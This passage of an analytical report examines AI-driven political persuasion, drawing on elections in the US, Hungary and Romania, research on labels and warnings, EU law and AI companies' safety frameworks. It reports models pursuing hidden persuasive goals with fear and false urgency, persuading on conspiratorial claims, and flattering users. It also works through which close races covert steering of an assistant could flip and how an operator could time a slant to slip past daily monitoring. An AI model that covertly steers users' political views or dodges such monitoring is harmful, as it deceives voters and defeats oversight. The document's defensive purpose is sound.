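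Other factors were pushing voters towards the Democrats. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and by early 2026 Trump's approval had fallen to new lows amid discontent over prices and the war with Iran (Brookings, 2026). The Pew Research Center found that Democratic supporters were much more enthusiastic about voting, according to Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026). AI may also have hurt the Republicans in a way unrelated to persuasion. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win.

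Any effect from the adverts would be invisible against forces like these. AI-made adverts accounted for less than 3% of the more than $7 billion spent on political advertising. If they had improved the Republican margin by a full point across the country, Democrats would have won the House vote by 14 points instead of 15, and nobody could have told the difference. Tadepalli's reasoning would also imply that ordinary adverts don't work. Republicans outspent Democrats by more than $400 million overall and still lost, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) found that in early October Republicans spent 36% more than Democrats on Senate races but got only 20% more broadcast airings, because they relied more on outside groups, which pay higher prices.

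The midterms are good evidence against a large effect. If AI-made adverts could move the whole electorate by 10 points, as much as a conversation moves paid volunteers, the party that bought nine-tenths of them would probably not have lost by 14 points. The midterms provide almost no evidence about effects of a point or less, the range the worked example suggests for covert steering.

The midterms also barely tested persuasion through conversation, the kind in which AI has beaten human experts. Viewers cannot argue with an advert, even one made with AI. In April, a Republican operative told Axios about AI agents that would phone voters to win them over, but the technology was not yet available (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). The text chatbots did hold conversations, but with too few voters to affect the result.

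A campaign could learn much more by randomly dividing a few hundred postcodes into three groups, showing conventional adverts in one, AI-made adverts in another and none in the third, then comparing the official results. If AI mainly makes adverts cheaper, the first two groups should vote alike, and the campaign would gain by having money left for more adverts.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

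Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 tested a much older form of information control. Viktor Orbán had governed since 2010, and his allies had bought up much of the private press. In 2018, pro-government owners handed hundreds of outlets to a single foundation. Public television also followed the government's line. During the campaign, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and groups close to it added AI-made videos, including some that showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, saying things he had not said.

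Fidesz still lost. Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority in parliament, and Orbán conceded that night. The usual explanations start with years of economic stagnation after severe inflation, along with poor public services and corruption. Magyar had been part of the Fidesz establishment, which made him harder to dismiss as a stranger to conservative voters. He spent about two years touring towns and villages and reached people through Facebook, where the government could not control how posts were ranked. Most opposition voters also united behind Tisza, whereas in earlier elections several parties had split the vote or formed awkward alliances.

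The result is evidence that media dominance can fail when living standards fall and opponents have their own channel. Still, Orbán might have lost earlier or by more without friendly media. Fidesz won two-thirds majorities in 2014, 2018 and 2022 while its control of the media grew, though an electoral system that favours the largest party contributed to each of them. Researchers could compare Russian towns that received NTV with towns that did not, but they have no equivalent comparison for Hungary.

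We also cannot separate the effect of the AI-made videos from that of everything else Fidesz did in the campaign. The videos repeated themes its media had pushed for years, chiefly that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Voters who believed this probably did not need a video to persuade them, and the videos gave little reason to reconsider to anyone who had stopped believing the government. They may also have reached mostly people who already followed pro-government pages.

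### Which elections are most exposed

An operator has the best chance in a contest that would be close anyway. Small districts can make a national result close even when the national vote is not. In 2024, Republicans kept control of the US House by winning three districts by about 800, 2,400 and 4,100 votes. If half of the 400,000 voters in a district used one assistant, and steering switched the votes of 1% of them, 2,000 votes would switch and the margin would change by 4,000. That would be enough to reverse two of those results and almost enough for the third. With the weaker effect from the Harris–Trump experiment, the change would be about 300 votes, and all three results would stand.

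Races with many candidates can also be close at the cutoff for a run-off. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court later annulled, only the top two candidates were due to advance, and fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third.

Persuasion can also change more votes when voters know little. Kalla and Broockman detected no effect of campaign contact in general elections, but they found that it did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply choose their usual party. Lin and colleagues' ballot-measure experiment fits this pattern.

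Late decisions also help the operator because the effect has little time to fade before people vote. Widespread early voting spreads decisions over several weeks, which makes a last-minute push less useful but gives steering throughout the campaign more chances to reach people as they fill in a ballot.

A presidential race between two famous candidates in a state that one party usually wins by 10 points meets none of these conditions. In the invented state, 250,000 voters would have to switch to reverse that margin, ten times the most favourable estimate for covert steering. A race in which a well-known incumbent seeks re-election in a bad economy would also be hard to move, as Orbán's defeat suggests. Control of every major source of news might do more, but it usually takes years to build.

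Even in a favourable year, an operator would struggle to know where to act. According to Morris, polls in 2026 missed the result by an average of 3.5 points, more than three times the largest effect in the worked example. The South Carolina and Iowa races that looked closest in the polls were not very close, and a race that looks safe may be decided by a few hundred votes. The operator would therefore have to slant answers in many races at once. The software makes that easy, but voters, journalists and rival campaigns in each place might notice.

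## What slows these channels: warnings, rules and rival messages

People who learn that someone is trying to influence them may resist. Regulators and courts can step in, AI companies can restrict their own models, and rivals can put out their own messages. How much these responses help depends on how much they reduce the influence before people vote or choose a side.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest response is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but this does not seem to weaken persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position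 it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale in the group without a disclosure, by 13.1 points in the group with the label, and by only 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the group without a disclosure, so the smaller effect did not come from people leaving early.

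Labels on written messages did no better. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labelled as written by an AI, messages labelled as written by a human expert and messages with no label. The 1,601 participants took part in 2024, and the topics were not very polarising, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. An earlier survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, though people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds.

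A warning that a chatbot may try to persuade people works better than a label, even if the warning doesn't say which side the chatbot will take. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short text that some participants read before a conversation with an AI. The text explained that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

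This matters because an operator who secretly slants an assistant will not publish the instructions. A school, newspaper or election authority could give the general warning without the operator's help, but nobody has tested whether it works against covert steering, or whether it still works after people have seen it many times. Even if it halved the effect, the number of switched votes in the invented state of 5 million voters would fall only from 25,000 to 12,500, still more than enough to reverse a result as close as Georgia's in 2020.

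Disclosure may also deter campaigns from using AI by making those that do unpopular. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. People rated the contact a little over half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale when an AI chatbot would do the talking. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. A campaign that uses AI openly may therefore lose goodwill and still get people to talk to it, although an imagined conversation is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real text message.

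### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The ineffective label did roughly the same thing. The rule may be more useful where people cannot easily tell, such as in a social media feed full of fake accounts, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test that.

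A separate law, Regulation 2024/900, covers political advertising and comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. Adverts must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, it must also explain the main criteria. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A lawyer might argue that an operator who deliberately slants an assistant before an election is engaged in political advertising, but someone would first have to discover the slant.

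The AI Act also prohibits some forms of manipulation. The ban covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. This rule would be hard to enforce against an assistant that moved its users' views on a tax policy by one point, because no single user would have suffered much.

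Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the advertising law's approach to chatbots, so that operators would have to disclose what their chatbots are trying to do. They acknowledge that operators could report this misleadingly, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Without audits, the rule would halve the influence of honest campaigns without reducing that of dishonest ones. Auditors would need to check the chatbot's training and sources as well as its system prompt.

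### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further and cancelled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who reported spending nothing on his campaign, came first in the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right opposition leader, came second with 19.2%, about 2,700 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

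On 28 November Romania's defence council accused TikTok of giving one candidate preferential treatment, and the court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election. Its main reasons were that Georgescu's campaign had broken funding rules and that his treatment on social media had distorted voters' choice.

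In March 2025 the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the court upheld their decision. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won the new first round on 4 May with 41%. But Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off on 18 May by 53.6% to 46.4%.

Nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu. If his TikTok supporters would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen minor candidates, the campaign would have had to win him about a sixth of his votes to put him in the run-off. That is possible, but most evidence on online campaigns suggests a much smaller effect. The contest for second place was far easier to change, because a campaign that reduced Ciolacu's total by 3,000 votes would have eliminated him.

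Georgescu's rise has other explanations. Many voters were angry about high prices and at the two parties that had governed together. In October the court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, whose supporters needed someone else to vote for. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of those two parties, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The declassified reports compared the operation to Russian ones but contained no direct proof that Russia had organised it.

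The rerun suggests that much of the support was real. In November, Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% of the vote. Six months later, with Georgescu barred and the authorities watching TikTok closely, Simion alone won 41%. But the increase could also reflect anger at the annulment, so it doesn't show what the original campaign achieved.

Critics of the annulment argued that it did more damage to democracy than TikTok had. Lasconi, who had expected to face Georgescu in the run-off, condemned it. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused Romania of cancelling an election on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, had accepted in January 2025 that courts may annul elections in exceptional cases. But it warned them not to rely only on secret intelligence and stressed how hard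 it is to prove that an online campaign changed a result.

The objection is strong. Four days after confirming the result, the judges cancelled more than 9 million votes without an estimate of how many the campaign had influenced. Simion later asked the same court to annul Dan's victory because of foreign interference, and the judges refused. A government that controlled its judges could stay in power by using the same argument to cancel an election it had lost.

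The best reply is that Romania held the rerun, nearly 65% of voters took part in its run-off, and the losing side accepted the result in practice. Letting the original run-off go ahead also risked putting a president elected with hidden funding in office before investigators could finish their work.

### What AI companies promise

AI companies could restrict political persuasion faster than any court, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. In December 2023 OpenAI published a safety framework that tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions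 of dollars in economic damage. A stolen election would count as severe only if it led to harm on that scale.

OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

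The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its list of dangers to research further. A safety researcher outside the company told Fortune that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a model's release. Such testing is hard, since the best experiments have needed thousands of participants. But researchers have run many of them, so OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a subject for research.

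European rules have since brought the subject back. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and it lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among four systemic risks. The framework describes levels of dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its older framework again, but the reason was that a model had neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

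Google moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderate security for such models, on the grounds that manipulation would do harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both arguments apply much better to a long election campaign than to a coup, in which a false report may need to be believed for only an hour.

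Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of AI manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or dietary supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. In another they gave it the goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards the researchers checked whether people had changed their views and whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

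On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, but was about equally persuasive either way. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one of the four measures. The results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test on British or American volunteers may not predict what a model could do elsewhere. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

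The policy result fits the earlier finding that a stream of factual claims persuades people better than psychological techniques do. It also shows a weakness in tracking manipulation, because an operator could change people's opinions with selected facts and never use any of the eight tactics that Google counts. Google distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses people's judgement, from persuasion through facts and evidence, which it considers mostly benign.

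Testing also does little to prevent misuse by the company itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* considers two main sources of harm, malicious users and models that act against their instructions. Google's framework mentions misuse by insiders but concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough. Those controls might stop an engineer from editing a prompt without permission, but they would not stop an executive from ordering the edit.

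Restrictions on users have been uneven too. In August 2025 tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial claims almost every time researchers asked them to, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI. When the researchers tested again, newer GPT and Claude models did better, while Gemini did worse.

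### Rival messages

A rival can counter a persuader by giving people the other side of the argument, without having to prove that the persuader broke a rule. Experiments suggest that this works when the same people hear both sides. In Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories, a second conversation more than undid the effect of the first.

Competition may also help people reach the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the models' help. But these questions had correct answers and the models could quote the text, whereas most arguments about taxes or immigration cannot be settled that way.

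The order of the messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. So a rival who replies late can still win most people back, if the reply comes before the decision.

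Rivals lose these advantages if one actor controls the channel. In the invented state, candidate B could not reply inside the conversations that steered voters towards A. If B texted every voter using B's own chatbot, B would win back at most about 8,500 of A's 25,000 votes. To cancel the effect, B would have to be about three times as persuasive or find a much better way to get people's attention.

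A rival may not know which messages to answer, because it cannot see voters' private conversations with an assistant. Users who suspect a slant might ask the assistant to argue the other side, but the operator controls that answer too.

An independent news source can greatly weaken an actor's control over information. In Peru, the small cable station Channel N was enough to spread a scandal that the bribed channels had not reported, and in Hungary the opposition reached voters through Facebook. An AI assistant used by half the population would have less influence than Peru's television channels had, as long as its users also read news from elsewhere. Comparing assistants would not help them if the leading ones all obeyed the same regulator.

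### How response times compare

An operator can change an assistant's answers within minutes. The table shows how long various responses took.

| Response | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Rival leader reaches the public | Erdoğan's video call, July 2016 | 2.4 hours after the coup began |
| Company disables the chatbot | Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | 16 hours after the update |
| Company restores the old model | GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 5 days after the rollout began |
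| Court annuls the vote | Romania, December 2024 | 12 days after the first round |
| Outside test confirms a slant | Grok's political answers, 2025 | About 8 weeks after the last big shift |
| Voters elect a president in the rerun | Romania, May 2025 | 25 weeks after the first round |
| New law takes effect | Article 50 of the AI Act | More than 5 years after the European Commission proposed the Act |

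The fastest responses were all to things many people could see. A change that nobody notices can continue until an outsider measures it. Eight weeks was quick by the standards of this research. Some of the delay is avoidable. Election authorities could pay independent researchers to ask the main assistants the same questions every day, keep the answers and publish any sudden change. Companies could require a second person, outside the chain of command, to approve edits that affect political subjects during a campaign. Neither measure is a general rule, and the second would work only if that person could refuse the owner.

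An operator could avoid these checks by waiting until the last week before a vote, but would lose much of the effect. If users brought up politics at a steady rate, one week would reach about an eighth as many people as eight weeks, and the 25,000 votes in the invented state would fall to about 3,000. The number would probably be higher than that, because people ask more about politics just before they vote and the effect would have less time to fade. Daily tests could be useful even if they missed some slants, because they could force operators into this shorter period. They would help much less in a coup, where the outcome may be clear before the next day's test.
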